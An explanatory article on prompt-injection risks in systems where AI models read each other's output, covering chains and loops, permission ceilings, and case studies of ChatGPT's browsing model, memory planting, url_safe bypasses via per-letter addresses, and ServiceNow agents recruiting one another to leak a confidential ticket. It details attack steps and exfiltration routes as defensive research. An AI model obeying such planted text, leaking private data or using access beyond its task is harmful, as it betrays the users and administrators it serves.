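# Model looping: security risks when AI models read each other's output

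## How AI models come to read each other's output

Model looping is an informal name for an arrangement in which AI models read each other's output. Many products now pass text from one model to another. For example, one model searches the web and a second writes up the findings, or one writes a program and a second reviews it. The arrangement is a chain if text travels in only one direction, and a model loop if the second model's output can come back to the first, directly or through other models. A channel is whatever carries the text, such as a message between two programs, a shared file, a row in a database, a support ticket, or a store of notes that a model keeps from one session to the next.

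The term "model looping" has no settled definition. Auth0, a company that sells login software, uses the term "agent graphs" for systems in which models read each other's output, and researchers mostly write about "multi-agent systems". The programmers who took up the word "loop" in 2026 usually meant any script that keeps calling a model until a task is done, with or without a second model. Engineers also use "looping" to describe how some neural networks run their data through the same layers several times before producing a word, but this happens inside one model and no text passes between systems. People also say that a chatbot is looping when it gets stuck repeating a phrase, a fault that can occur without a second model or an attacker.

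An outsider who can write a web page, an email or a bug report that one model reads may be able to influence what that model writes, and so what the next model reads. How much harm follows depends on which models are connected, which way text passes between them, and what each model is allowed to do.

### From a line of text to an action

At each step, a language model receives a single body of text, called its context. The context holds the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents or results that the harness, the software surrounding the model, has added. An agent is a language model whose harness lets it call tools, read the results and continue. *Whispers in the Machine* (Evertz, Chlosta and colleagues, 2024) describes how a tool call works. The model writes structured text that names a tool and supplies its parameters, and the harness intercepts this text,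 runs the tool and adds the result to the context. For example, if a user asks an agent what is on for Tuesday, the model writes a call to the calendar, the harness looks up the day and adds three appointments to the context, and the model writes its answer from them.

The model is vulnerable when the result comes back, because instructions and data reach it as plain text in one stream, separated only by special markers. Training encourages models to give the developer's instructions priority, but Evertz and colleagues note that no hard boundary enforces this. A prompt injection is text that a model treats as an instruction although its author had no authority to give one. The injection is indirect when it appears in material that the model reads while working.

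Evertz and colleagues tested an attack on an agent that can use both Google Mail and Google Drive. The user asks the agent to summarize the latest email, which an attacker has written. The email contains an instruction to find a certain file in the user's Drive and mail it to the attacker. The researchers put a four-digit password in the file and ran the attack 100 times on each of two sizes of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. The attacker received the password in 99% of the attempts, and both failures came from a botched tool call. Both models date from 2024, so the rate is not a reliable estimate for current models.

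The mail agent closely fits an older security term, "confused deputy", which means a program with legitimate authority that someone without that authority tricks into using it on their behalf. The user had given the agent access to the Drive, and the attacker, who had no access, obtained the file through the agent without breaking into anything. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey of agent designs, applies the term to agents with tools and lists web pages, documents, tickets and tool outputs among the routes an attacker can use.

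The email crossed a trust boundary, a point where data passes from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted one. Anyone can write to an inbox, and here the inbox fed a program that could open private files. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (Brauchler, 2024), written for the security firm NCC Group, recommends that architects treat the model itself as a potential attacker and deny it anything they would deny to the people whose text it reads. A second model adds another boundary, between the two models, which is easy to overlook because the text that crosses it comes from the company's own software. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) likewise says that messages between agents create injection channels "invisible to perimeter defenses".

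### Where planted text can go

A directed graph can show how text moves between models. Each model is a point, and an arrow runs from one point to another wherever text that the first model writes can enter the context of the second. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) also includes users, tools and document databases as points, and gives an example of how such a graph grows while a system runs. A user asks an SMS agent to read a newly received message, which makes two points and one arrow. When the SMS agent then contacts a second agent that manages the system's settings, this adds a third point and a second arrow, and whoever sent the SMS now has a path to the settings.

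Two agents that both read and write the same file can read each other's output even if they never message each other directly, so a diagram of who reads whom needs arrows in both directions. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) points out that this kind of visibility determines the path along which injected text can spread. In some agent frameworks, workers communicate only through a manager, in a hub-and-spoke layout. In others, every message goes into a shared state that all participants see. Both layouts contain loops. In the hub-and-spoke layout, each worker reports to the manager and the manager writes the next instructions, so text from one worker can reach any other in two steps.

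Write $R(u)$ for the set of models that one can reach from model $u$ by following arrows, with $u$ itself included, and $P(v)$ for the set of things that model $v$ may do. An attacker who plants text at $u$ can then hope for at most

$$\bigcup_{v \in R(u)} P(v).$$

In a chain that runs from A to B to C, an attacker's text may reach all three models if planted at A, but only C if planted there. Auth0 says that when A's output becomes B's input, compromising A compromises everything downstream. In a loop, every model can reach every other, so $R(u)$ is the same set wherever the attacker starts, and the attacker can gain at most the combined permissions of all the models in the loop. When the first model to read the attacker's text passes an instruction on to a second, the attack is a second-order prompt injection.

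The formula gives a ceiling, and actual attacks may fall well short of it, because each model along the way has to pass the text on in a form that the next one acts on. In *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a similar process using false claims, such as a claim that an expense had been approved. They first kept the final message fixed and changed only the route by which it arrived. None of 27 comparisons across four models showed an effect that met their threshold for a large one. They then let the models in between rewrite the message. In one setting, changing the route now lowered the rate at which GPT-5.4 carried out the wrongful action by 33 percentage points, but raised it by 7 points for Llama 4 Maverick. Rewriting by the relays apparently matters more than the route, and it is hard to predict whether it will raise or lower the rate of wrongful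 actions.

In the graph that Zhu and colleagues use, an arrow between two agents only lets one send the other a message. It does not grant the right to approve an action or use a tool. When they gave the models invalid proofs of approval, Llama and Nvidia's Nemotron still asked for the protected action in more than half of the trials. The tool checked the signatures and carried out none of the requests, which was guaranteed because they had built it to reject invalid proofs. "Combined permissions" can therefore include only what the tools will do at a model's request without proof of approval. The tool did accept a false claim that came with a valid proof from a compromised signer.

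An example with two models shows the difference between a chain and a loop. Model A can read the web but has no confidential data, while Model B can open a company's customer files but cannot reach the web.

Suppose first that model B reads model A's output, but A doesn't read B's. A fetches web pages and summarises them, and B uses the summaries to write briefings for an employee. An attacker plants an instruction on one of the pages, A's summary includes it, and B follows it. B might now open the wrong customer's file, put a false figure into the briefing or, if it has permission to edit records, change one. This is already serious, but the customer files stay inside the company because B has no route to the outside and nothing B writes goes back to A.

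If B can also ask A to look something up, the instruction on the page can tell B to include a customer's details in its next request. To fetch a page, A must send the page's address to the server that hosts it, and an address can contain arbitrary text. The customer's details can therefore travel from B to A, and from A to the attacker's server. Both models keep to their individual restrictions, because A never opens a customer file and B never accesses the web. Brauchler recounts a real case in which Google's Bard leaked data through an address. A malicious document led the model to embed an image from an attacker's site with the chat history appended to the image's address.

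A leak can happen without a loop. If a third model, C, receives B's output and can send email, the chain from A to B to C can do the same damage. In a chain, the attack works only if the model that reads outside text comes first, followed by the one with the secrets and then the one that can send data out. In a loop, the order doesn't matter, so a designer can't prevent the leak by putting the model that can send data out first.

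A designer can remove either arrow, with different effects. Removing the arrow from B to A keeps the files from getting out, but an attacker can still steer B. Brauchler proposes removing the arrow from A to B. In his example, a trusted model serves the user, and a separate model without access to confidential functions summarises product reviews that anyone could have written. The trusted model requests a summary and leaves a placeholder in its answer. Ordinary code later replaces the placeholder with the summary, so the trusted model never reads it. A malicious review can then affect only the text on the user's screen. However, the trusted model cannot reason about what the reviews contain, which is the purpose of many products. Information-flow control is an attempt to make the arrow safe without removing it, by labelling data by origin or secrecy and restricting actions according to the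 labels.

### How long planted text lasts

In a loop, text that has no effect on the pass when it arrives may take effect on the next one. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a study with machine-checked proofs, gives an example with a single model. On every pass, the software reads a confidential daily report, posts it to the workspace of a user named Alice, then reads an email and shows it to her. Reading the report switches on the tool for sending messages out, and reading an untrusted email switches it off. On the first pass, the attacker's email arrives and switches the tool off. On the second pass, the new report switches the tool back on while the old email is still in the context, and the model follows the email's instructions and sends the new report to the attacker. The fix is to start every pass with an empty context and have the new session, rather than the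 report, switch the tools on. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* uses a similar fix, resetting the agents' contexts at the end of every round.

The harness builds each new context using an update rule, which determines what text is kept from one step to the next. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (Kaplanski, 2026) distinguishes three such rules. Let $X_t$ be the context at step $t$ and $Y_t$ the model's output. The symbol $\|$ joins two texts, and clip removes the oldest text once the whole exceeds a fixed length.

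| Rule | Next context | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Append | $X_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}(X_t \,\|\, Y_t)$ | A growing transcript or log of tool results |
| Replace | $X_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}(Y_t)$ | Summarise, discard the old text, continue from the summary |
| Dialog | $X_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}(X_t \,\|\, \text{labelled } Y_t)$ | A chat in which every turn carries the name of a role |

Kaplanski then measured how long inserted text keeps steering a loop. In the main experiment, gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, continued its own text for 30 steps under the append rule, with a context limit of 12,000 characters. Partway through each run, Kaplanski inserted text from the late steps of a different run, so that it looked like a plausible continuation. He tested eight lengths, from 20 to 400 tokens (about 300 words), with 200 runs for each length. To decide where a run had ended up, he turned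 the last 4,000 characters of its context into a numerical vector and sorted the vectors into 12 clusters.

Two runs from the same starting point, with no text inserted, ended in different clusters 34.7% of the time because of random sampling alone. The figure rose to 41.5% with 20 inserted tokens, 51% with 50, and 67% with 400, so the inserted text accounts for at most about 32 percentage points. Lasting effects were rarer. At 400 tokens, 69 of the 200 runs visibly jumped to a new cluster when the text was inserted. By the end, 32 of them (16% of all runs) were still in that cluster, 13 had gone back, and 24 had drifted somewhere else.

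Much of this recovery happens because the length limit pushes the inserted text out of the context within 10 to 15 steps. When Kaplanski let the model keep its full history, about half of the runs with 400 inserted tokens jumped and were still outside their original cluster at the end, rising to 75–80% at 1,500 tokens. The stricter measure, which counts only runs that stay in the exact cluster they jumped to, reached 51% at 1,500 tokens, fell to 32% at 2,000 and recovered to 41% at 3,000. Kaplanski attributes most of the dip to the timing of the measurement, because the dip largely disappeared when he ran the loops for another 50 steps.

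Almost every run switched under the replace rule, which is nearly true by definition because the inserted text became the next context. When the model could see the text for one step but its own output still formed the next context, between 12% and 32% of runs switched. In a loop of several models, a hand-off by summary works like the replace rule. Planted text has to get into the summary first, but once it is there, no older material remains to offset it.

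These numbers apply only loosely to attacks. Kaplanski fed one model its own output, and the inserted text never contained a command. The clusters group texts by topic, but an attacker usually cares about what the model does. A model that follows an injected instruction for a single step may already have done harm, such as sending a file, even if the loop later returns to its topic.

### Why products contain loops

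Attackers can build loops out of several models. Ordinary products also contain loops, because a model that delegates a task to another model has to read the result.

On agentic platforms, which let companies assemble agents for office work, a general agent typically splits a request and gives the parts to specialists. It then reads their answers and decides what to do next. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical set of agents, consisting of a supervisor, researcher, validator and executor, to study how a compromised agent with few privileges can influence one with more, a risk that a single model working alone does not have. Paul and Nandy count 14 routes of attack on multi-agent systems, three of which involve manipulating the orchestrator, the agent that hands out the work.

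Delegation does not always divide permissions, though. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) examined three coding agents (OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and the open-source OpenCode) against a list of 599 sensitive outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project. It scored each participant from 0 to 1 by how much of the list it can bring about, with less credit for outcomes that require others to take part. In Codex, a sub-agent has the same score as the assistant that started it, in every mode. In Gemini CLI's default mode, the main assistant and its "generalist" helper both score 0.527, while a helper meant for investigation scores 0.115. If parent and child hold the same permissions, the loop adds nothing to the union in the formula above, and an attacker who reaches the child can do as much damage as one who reaches the parent.

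The return path matters more where designers deliberately separated permissions. In one mode of Codex, a second model reviews the assistant's requests, and 279 of the 597 outcomes possible in that mode require both models to take part. Planted text that reaches the reviewer along with a request could undo this separation if it deceives the reviewer. Chen and colleagues measured what the settings permit but did not test whether such an attack works.

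Loops became fashionable in programming in 2026. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, said that he no longer prompts Claude himself and has loops that do it: "My job is to write loops." Peter Steinberger, who created the agent OpenClaw and works at OpenAI, told programmers that "you should be designing loops that prompt your agents". Both remarks spread widely. Osmani (2026) explained the practice in *Loop Engineering*, whose title became the common name for it, and warned about how many tokens it can use. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for programmers, reported that the term was trending, and general business publications such as Business Today followed with explainers. *Three Key Loops for Building Great Software*, a letter from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, calls the term a "hot buzzphrase" and describes the basic version of the practice, in which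 an agent writes code, tests it and keeps going until the code meets its specification.

That basic version needs only one model. In *The Coming Loop*, Ronacher (2026) distinguishes two things that programmers call a loop. In the first, which is inside every coding agent, the model calls a tool, takes in the result and calls another. The second, newer loop is outside the agent. When the agent stops, a harness checks whether the work is finished and, if it isn't, continues the session, adds a message, or starts a fresh session with a modified context. Ronacher finds that such loops produce overcomplicated code and has had little success with them for software he cares about, but he reports that they work very well for translating programs between languages, for performance experiments and for security scanning. The harness needs some signal to determine whether to continue, and many successful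 loops get that signal from another model acting as judge or orchestrator. If that model's verdict goes back to the model that did the work, the programmer has built a model loop, even if they don't think of it as one.

*Replacing prompts with loops* (Zarar, 2026) gives a complete example, a shell script that uses two models from rival companies to repair unreliable software tests. The script runs the full set of tests. If any fail, it reruns the failures, saves the logs to disk and condenses them into a digest of at most 64 kilobytes. Claude reads the digest and edits the code. The script then sends only Claude's changes to Codex for review. Codex must reply in a fixed format, with a verdict of "ok" or "changes requested" and a list of findings, each with a severity, a file, a line and a message. Claude receives the findings and applies those it considers valid, and the script sends the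 changes back to Codex, for at most five rounds. The process ends after three clean test runs in a row or twenty runs in total. If the code has changed, the script submits it as a proposed change to the project.

Zarar uses two models because a reviewer with different weights and a separate context starts from the finished change and looks for ways it could be wrong, while the model that wrote the change has followed a single line of reasoning. In one case, Claude repaired a test involving email, and Codex noticed that the program would have suppressed the test's error reports. Claude then corrected the fix. If Codex's finding had not been sent back to Claude, it would have waited for a person to read it.

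He designed the script to save tokens and keep the process predictable, but several of his choices also narrow the channels. Codex never sees the logs or the conversation. The script can reject a reply that breaks the format, and the stop condition, the rule that ends the loop, is in ordinary code that counts rounds and that neither model controls. But the "message" in each finding is still free text, and it goes to the model that can edit files. The changes that Codex reads may also contain comments in plain English. Claude may edit test files, which the script then runs after loading the project's environment files, a common place for passwords and access keys. The script forbids Claude to edit the environment files themselves, but anyone who managed to steer Claude's edits would have code running on the next pass with access to whatever those files hold.

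In workflow automation the loop is often harder to see, because the models may never exchange a message. A typical design begins as a chain. *Simulating Model-to-Model Prompt Injection in LLM-Powered Security Pipelines* (schoi1337, 2025) describes one for security alerts. The first model summarises an event, the second reads the summary and assigns a risk level, and the third reads both and recommends whether to ignore the event, monitor it, raise an alert or escalate. Nothing returns to the first model. But the chain would become a loop if a company had the third model write its recommendation into the event's ticket, and had the first model summarise the ticket again after every update. A loop can form through email or customer records in the same way, hours or days after the first model ran. It may also connect products that different departments bought, in which case each department would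 see only its own chain.

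## ChatGPT and its browsing model

Chatbot users may be dealing with more than one model without knowing it. In 2025, when someone asked ChatGPT to summarise a web page, a second model that called itself SearchGPT apparently read the page and reported back. *HackedGPT*, a study of this arrangement that the security company Tenable published in November 2025, describes seven vulnerabilities and attack techniques. Several of them, used together, let a stranger extract private data from a blog reader's ChatGPT account by posting a comment on the blog.

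### What the separation could prevent

By default, ChatGPT can keep facts about a user, which OpenAI calls memories, from one conversation to the next. The harness appends these memories to the system prompt, the instructions that come before every conversation, so ChatGPT has them in its context whatever the user asks. *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection*, a post on security researcher Johann Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, reports that the system prompt also held information about past chats. Anyone who could get ChatGPT to follow an instruction could ask it for both the memories and the information about past chats.

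According to Tenable, ChatGPT called a tool that passed a page's address to its browsing model, SearchGPT, which fetched the page and wrote an answer without seeing the user's memories or conversation. ChatGPT then showed that answer unchanged or used it to write its own. Tenable found browsing "extremely susceptible to prompt injection", but a malicious page that took control of SearchGPT could get no private data from it. In *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT*, an advisory on part of the same research, Tenable wrote that this isolation was "presumably intended" to reduce the risk from injected text.

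Tenable had to write "presumably" because it was studying the product from outside. Its evidence for the design was that the system identified itself as SearchGPT when browsing and as ChatGPT when talking to the user, and that the browsing answer contained no emojis in an account with a memory asking for them in every response. Both observations fit a second model without access to memories, but they would also fit a single model that OpenAI ran twice, the second time under another name and without the memories. Tenable also uses the name SearchGPT inconsistently. Its *OpenAI SearchGPT Results Tampering with Prompt Injection* (2025) lists the affected product as "ChatGPT 4o With Search (SearchGPT)", which seems to mean the whole chatbot in search mode.

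The attack depends on ChatGPT and SearchGPT having separate contexts, so it makes little difference whether they also had different weights. It matters more whether SearchGPT lacked the private data, and an answer without emojis is fairly weak evidence that it did.

### From a comment to ChatGPT's own conversation

Tenable set up blogs with dummy content and left an instruction in the comments. In the full attack, the user asks ChatGPT to summarise a post. SearchGPT reads the page, including the comments, and follows the planted instruction to end its answer with another instruction, this one for ChatGPT. The answer appears in the conversation as ChatGPT's reply. No private data has leaked at this point. When the user sends a follow-up message, ChatGPT receives the whole conversation again, finds the instruction in what looks like its own earlier reply, and follows it. Tenable calls this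 technique "conversation injection".

This is a second-order prompt injection, and it needs both models to comply. ChatGPT, which had the private data, never saw the web page, so the instruction would not have reached it if SearchGPT had ignored the comment and summarised the post. If SearchGPT complied but ChatGPT didn't, the attacker would control only the summary, which can still do harm. In Tenable's phishing demonstration, SearchGPT adds a link to a malicious site at the end of its summary, and a user who trusts ChatGPT may click on it.

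The separation made theft harder. If SearchGPT follows a planted instruction with probability $p$, and ChatGPT then follows the instruction in SearchGPT's output with probability $q$, the attack gets through both models with probability $pq$. If both were one half, the attack would succeed a quarter of the time. Tenable showed successful runs but gave no success rates, so neither $p$ nor $q$ is known.

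According to Tenable, ChatGPT followed the instruction because it did not recognise that SearchGPT had written the text. This is plausible, since a stranger's comment had become part of the assistant's side of the conversation. But Tenable did not report testing the same instruction elsewhere in ChatGPT's context, such as in a tool result labelled as web content, so it is unclear how much the text's position contributed.

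Limiting what a browsing model can access does not protect the model that reads its answer. SearchGPT had almost no permissions, but its text could reach ChatGPT, so an attacker could potentially exploit anything ChatGPT could see or do. Reducing that potential harm requires changes to the path from SearchGPT back to ChatGPT, such as restricting what the browsing model may return.

Showing SearchGPT's answer to the user unchanged did not close this path, because the answer stayed in the conversation history and ChatGPT read it on the next turn. Brauchler's placeholder design for product reviews is similar, and it protects the trusted model only if the placeholder also stays in the history in place of the text it stands for.

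### How the data left

The stolen data left through image addresses, as in the Bard leak, not back through SearchGPT. When ChatGPT puts an image in a reply, the user's browser requests the image's address.

OpenAI introduced a check against this, called url_safe, in December 2023, according to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. Before showing a link or an image, the interface sent the address to OpenAI's servers, which checked whether it was safe. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* (2025) reports that addresses on bing.com always passed. Links in Bing's search results are bing.com addresses that redirect to the listed site, so anyone whose site Bing had indexed had a bing.com address that led to it.

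These redirect addresses cannot be altered, so an attacker cannot append data to them. Tenable got around this by having Bing index one page for every letter of the alphabet. ChatGPT could then spell out the private data as a series of images, and the attacker's server could read it from the order of the requests. To send "Hello", ChatGPT would write the links for H, E, L, L and O. The method is slow and somewhat unreliable. Rehberger notes that requests may arrive out of order and that browsers keep copies of what they have already fetched, so the second L in "Hello" might never reach the server.

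The user could still see the strange instruction at the end of SearchGPT's answer. Tenable found that a bug in the ChatGPT website could hide it. When displaying a code block, the website left out anything after the first word on the block's opening line, but ChatGPT still received that text. An attacker could make the reply look harmless by having SearchGPT write the instruction there.

This display bug was separate from the injection. If OpenAI had fixed only the bug, an attentive user might have noticed the instruction, but ChatGPT would still have read it. An attacker could also succeed without the bug if the user sent another message anyway. Closing the gap in url_safe would have stopped data from leaving by this route, but both models would still have followed the planted text.

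### Persistence through memory

An instruction in the conversation history lasts only as long as the conversation. Tenable found that text from SearchGPT could also make ChatGPT update its memories. In the demonstration, ChatGPT stored a memory that the user wanted every response to include the image links that leaked private data. It then leaked data each time the user sent a message in any conversation, without anyone visiting the blog again.

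Starting with an empty context stopped the two-pass attack with the confidential report in the previous section, but it does not help here. A new conversation discards the old messages, but the harness adds the memories, including the planted one, to the new context. The user has to find and delete the planted memory. Settings files can carry instructions between sessions of a coding agent in much the same way.

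An attacker can plant a memory without a second model. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, meant to plant promotional memories. Many were behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opened an assistant with a prompt already filled in, which asked for a summary and told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. The assistant received the prompt as if the user had typed it, with no other model reading it first. Microsoft counted attempts and reports that their effectiveness varied between assistants and over time. Still, these were real businesses targeting real users, whereas Tenable attacked its own test sites.

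### What worked on GPT-4o and GPT-5

Tenable did most of its research on GPT-4o and later confirmed that several of the attacks also worked on GPT-5. It published these demonstrations:

| Demonstration | Shown on GPT-4o | Shown on GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing link in the summary of a blog post | Yes | Yes |
| Answer manipulated through a search result | Yes | Yes |
| Private data leaked after a planted comment | No | Yes |
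| Memory that leaks data in every conversation | Yes | No |

A "No" means that Tenable published no demonstration, not that the attack failed. Tenable told OpenAI in December 2024, months before GPT-5 came out, that the method could plant and extract memories, so some form of the leak evidently worked on an older model. There is no result, positive or negative, for the planted memory on GPT-5.

In the search demonstration, the user did not supply a link. Tenable created a website about a made-up niche topic, the "LLM Ninjas", and asked ChatGPT about it. The site recognised OpenAI's crawler by details in its requests and served the instruction only to that crawler, so Bing and ordinary visitors saw a normal page. Hardly any other sites competed for the query, which made it easier to get the page into the search results. An attacker targeting a common question would have to get a page ranked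 above established ones.

### Fixes and the position in 2026

Tenable wrote in November 2025 that it had worked with OpenAI to fix "some of the vulnerabilities", but did not list which ones. SecurityWeek's *Researchers Hack ChatGPT Memories and Web Search Features* also reported that OpenAI had patched some of them and that some methods still worked on GPT-5.

Tenable's advisories clearly document one fix, for links that open ChatGPT with a prompt and submit it automatically, a kind of link Microsoft later found in use. According to Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025), OpenAI rolled out a first fix to everyone by 30 April 2025, but Tenable found a week later that the problem persisted. In July, OpenAI replied that it had added protections against automatic submission and improved its URL check. The advisories on url_safe and on planted memories,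 whose timelines stop in March 2025, record no fix.

OpenAI then tightened its control over addresses, around August 2025 by Rehberger's account. *ZombieAgent*, by the security company Radware, describes a way past the new rules. ChatGPT would no longer add anything to an address, so Radware supplied a finished address for every letter and digit. It used a separate set for each position to keep the characters in order, so spelling out $b$ characters takes $36b$ addresses.

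OpenAI had also restricted memory. ChatGPT could not use memories in a chat after it had used a connector (a link to an outside service such as Gmail), and it could not open an attacker's addresses from memory. But it could read its memories first and then use a connector, so Radware planted a memory telling ChatGPT to open a certain email before every answer and follow the instructions in it. The email contained the addresses, so the memory did not need to. ChatGPT itself read both the malicious file and the email. Radware reported the problem in September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December.

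OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains the current approach. OpenAI concedes that a list of trusted sites is not enough, because a trusted site may redirect to an untrusted one, which is how the bing.com links got through. ChatGPT now loads an address automatically only if a separate crawler, with no access to users' conversations, has already found that exact address on the public web. Otherwise it looks for another source or warns the user. An address that ChatGPT has just composed from someone's private data will not be in the crawler's index, but one page per letter could be. Rehberger considers that trick still viable, although he had not tested the feature recently. OpenAI adds that the check does not stop a page from containing harmful instructions.

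Researchers can no longer repeat Tenable's tests on the same product. OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o and GPT-5 would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* lists only short extensions, the last of which let business and education customers use GPT-4o in custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April. These retirements don't show that the newer models resist conversation injection. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) gives a more direct reason for optimism. It reports that ChatGPT's safety training leads it to refuse in most of the cases OpenAI knows of, and that the URL check is there for the rest. The post does not explain how ChatGPT now treats text returned from browsing.

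An outside test in August 2026 was also encouraging. *The Framing Gap* (2026) tested whether instructions in material that models read could make them leak a confidential value. The ChatGPT product leaked it in none of 48 valid trials, while the model reached through OpenAI's programming interface leaked it in up to 100% of trials. The researchers could not see inside the product, so they did not attribute the difference to any particular defence. Zero leaks in 48 independent trials would still be compatible with a true leak rate of about 6%, and the test did not repeat Tenable's attack.

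Users at higher risk can turn on Lockdown Mode, an optional setting. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* describes how it limits browsing to cached pages, so that no live request leaves OpenAI's network. SecurityBrief UK reports that it also removes images from replies, which would block the route Tenable used to extract data. Planted text in a cached page can still enter the context, and the setting leaves memory unchanged, so a planted memory could still bias later answers.

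## ServiceNow agents that recruit one another

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to run help desks, personnel departments and other office work. Its AI product, Now Assist, includes agents that summarise support tickets, update records and send email. In November 2025, the security company AppOmni reported that a user with permission to do little more than file a ticket could use these agents to get the contents of a ticket they were not allowed to read.

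In Now Assist, software picks the second agent while the task is running, from whichever agents the company has made available, whereas in the ChatGPT attack the second model was always the one the user was talking to. The attacker doesn't need to know which agents exist, because they can plant text instructing the first agent to look for help.

### How the agents found each other

In research for AppOmni, Aaron Costello found that one Now Assist agent could call on another if three conditions held, which they did by default. The underlying language model had to support agent discovery, which lets agents find each other, and both models offered for conversations did. The two agents had to be on the same team, and ServiceNow automatically put agents on one team if they were deployed to the same channel, such as the Virtual Agent chat window. Finally, each agent had to be marked as discoverable,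 which happened when an administrator published it.

ServiceNow's *Managing AI agents in Virtual Agent Designer* explains "discoverable" as letting the system invoke an agent that matches what a user says. Marking an agent discoverable also let the system invoke it when another agent needed help, which an administrator could easily miss.

Two background components handle these requests. The AiA ReAct Engine passes information between agents and assigns tasks. When the engine needs an agent for a task, the Orchestrator searches the discoverable agents on the team and chooses the most suitable one. According to ServiceNow's *Understand the Now Assist AI agents* (2025), agents also use the Orchestrator when they run into difficulties. An attacker can therefore bring in a second agent by giving the first one a task it cannot do alone.

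### From one ticket to another

Costello set up two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents in a channel that only an administrator could use. One categorises incident tickets, which it can read and summarise. The other manages records and can read, create and update them in many tables. He also created a user who could file tickets but could not read other people's. The attack then ran as follows:

1. The user files a ticket. Its description tells any agent reading it to copy the description of a second, confidential ticket into this one before doing anything else, and to find other agents if it can't do so itself.
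2. The administrator asks for help with the new ticket, and the categorising agent reads it.
3. The categorising agent treats the planted text as part of its task. It has no tool for updating records, so it needs another agent.
4. The Orchestrator finds the record-management agent, which reads the confidential ticket and writes its description into the attacker's ticket.
5. The user opens their own ticket and reads the confidential text.

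Like the ChatGPT attack, this is a second-order prompt injection. In other tests, Costello used more complex text to get agents to give a malicious user the administrator role. Where the system could send email, he also got them to send the contents of records to an outside address.

The attack needed a second agent to copy the ticket only because ServiceNow had divided the tools between two agents. The return path mattered less than in the example with the web reader and the customer files, because the record-management agent could both read the secret and write it where the attacker would see it. Returning an answer to the first agent did help hide the theft, because the planted text told the agent to finish its original task afterwards, so the administrator could still get the expected summary.

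The planted text did not copy itself, and the stolen description replaced it, so anyone who opened the ticket later would not find the instruction in that field. An investigator would have to look elsewhere, such as the table of tool executions, which keeps its records for 13 months according to ServiceNow's *Now Assist AI agents reference* (2025).

### Whose permissions the agents used

By default, the agents ran with the privileges of the person who started the conversation, not those of the person who wrote the ticket. Both agents in Costello's test therefore had the administrator's privileges. ServiceNow's access rules worked correctly when they stopped the attacker from opening the confidential ticket and let the administrator's agent open it, but the agent had become a confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its privileges on an attacker's behalf.

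The ceiling on an attacker's gains from the first section needs a small change here. Let $T(v)$ be the actions that agent $v$'s tools can perform, and $A(x)$ the actions that the account of employee $x$ may perform. If the attacker's text reaches agent $u$ while it is working for $x$, the attacker can hope for at most

$$A(x) \cap \bigcup_{v \in R(u)} T(v),$$

where $R(u)$ is again the set of agents that text can reach from $u$. The attacker's own permissions do not appear in the formula. They matter only for planting the text and, in this case, for reading the result. The same ticket would do less harm if an employee with access to only a few records had asked for the summary.

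ServiceNow's *Important considerations for using Now Assist for IT Service Management (ITSM)* (2025) describes two ways companies can change $A(x)$. They can run an agent as a separate AI user instead of as the person in the conversation, and they can use "role masking" to limit the roles an agent may use while it runs tools. Role masking would have stopped the theft if it had removed the record agent's right to read the confidential ticket. A separate AI user helps only if its account has narrow permissions. Otherwise, even a junior employee's request could trigger the attack with wide permissions.

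### Why the injection protection did not stop it

ServiceNow's prompt injection protection was on throughout Costello's tests. AppOmni does not explain why the protection failed, and outsiders know little about how it works. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agent products hosted at MIT, lists ServiceNow's background guardrails as unclear. ServiceNow's *Now Assist organization and tools* mentions guardrails that administrators configure, and logs of detections that help them decide what to block. A detection may therefore not always stop an agent, but this does not establish what happened in Costello's tests.

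The wording of the planted text probably helped the attack. It asked for a field to be copied from one ticket into another, which is ordinary help-desk work. The request was harmful only because of who had written it and who would read the result, and a filter that examines the text alone can't detect either. The attack was even harder for the second agent to detect, because its task came from the product's own engine.

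### What ServiceNow and AppOmni recommended

ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended, and it updated its documentation to describe the risk more clearly. Costello told The Hacker News that the behaviour "isn't a bug in the AI" but was alarming because the default settings produced it. The companies disagree about who should bear the risk. ServiceNow leaves it to customers to restrict their agents, while AppOmni believes that many customers don't know their agents can recruit each other. AppOmni sells a monitoring product for this problem, so it gains if customers worry about it, but its description of the defaults largely agrees with ServiceNow's documentation.

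AppOmni mainly recommends supervised execution, where the agent waits for the user to approve each action, for any tool that can read or change records or send email. AppOmni says the attacks succeed only when tools run fully autonomously, so the discovery defaults were not enough by themselves to make the attacks work. Supervision stops an attack if the user notices a problem. An administrator might notice a request to open an unrelated ticket, but could well approve the action if they see only a request to update the current ticket.

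Supervision also removes much of the autonomy that ServiceNow is selling. Fortune (2026) describes the company's newer "AI specialists", which complete whole business processes without human intervention. ServiceNow claims that its specialist resolves service-desk cases 99% faster than human staff, and the software company Docusign hopes to have 90% of its IT tickets resolved autonomously. Neither would be possible if a person had to approve every read and update.

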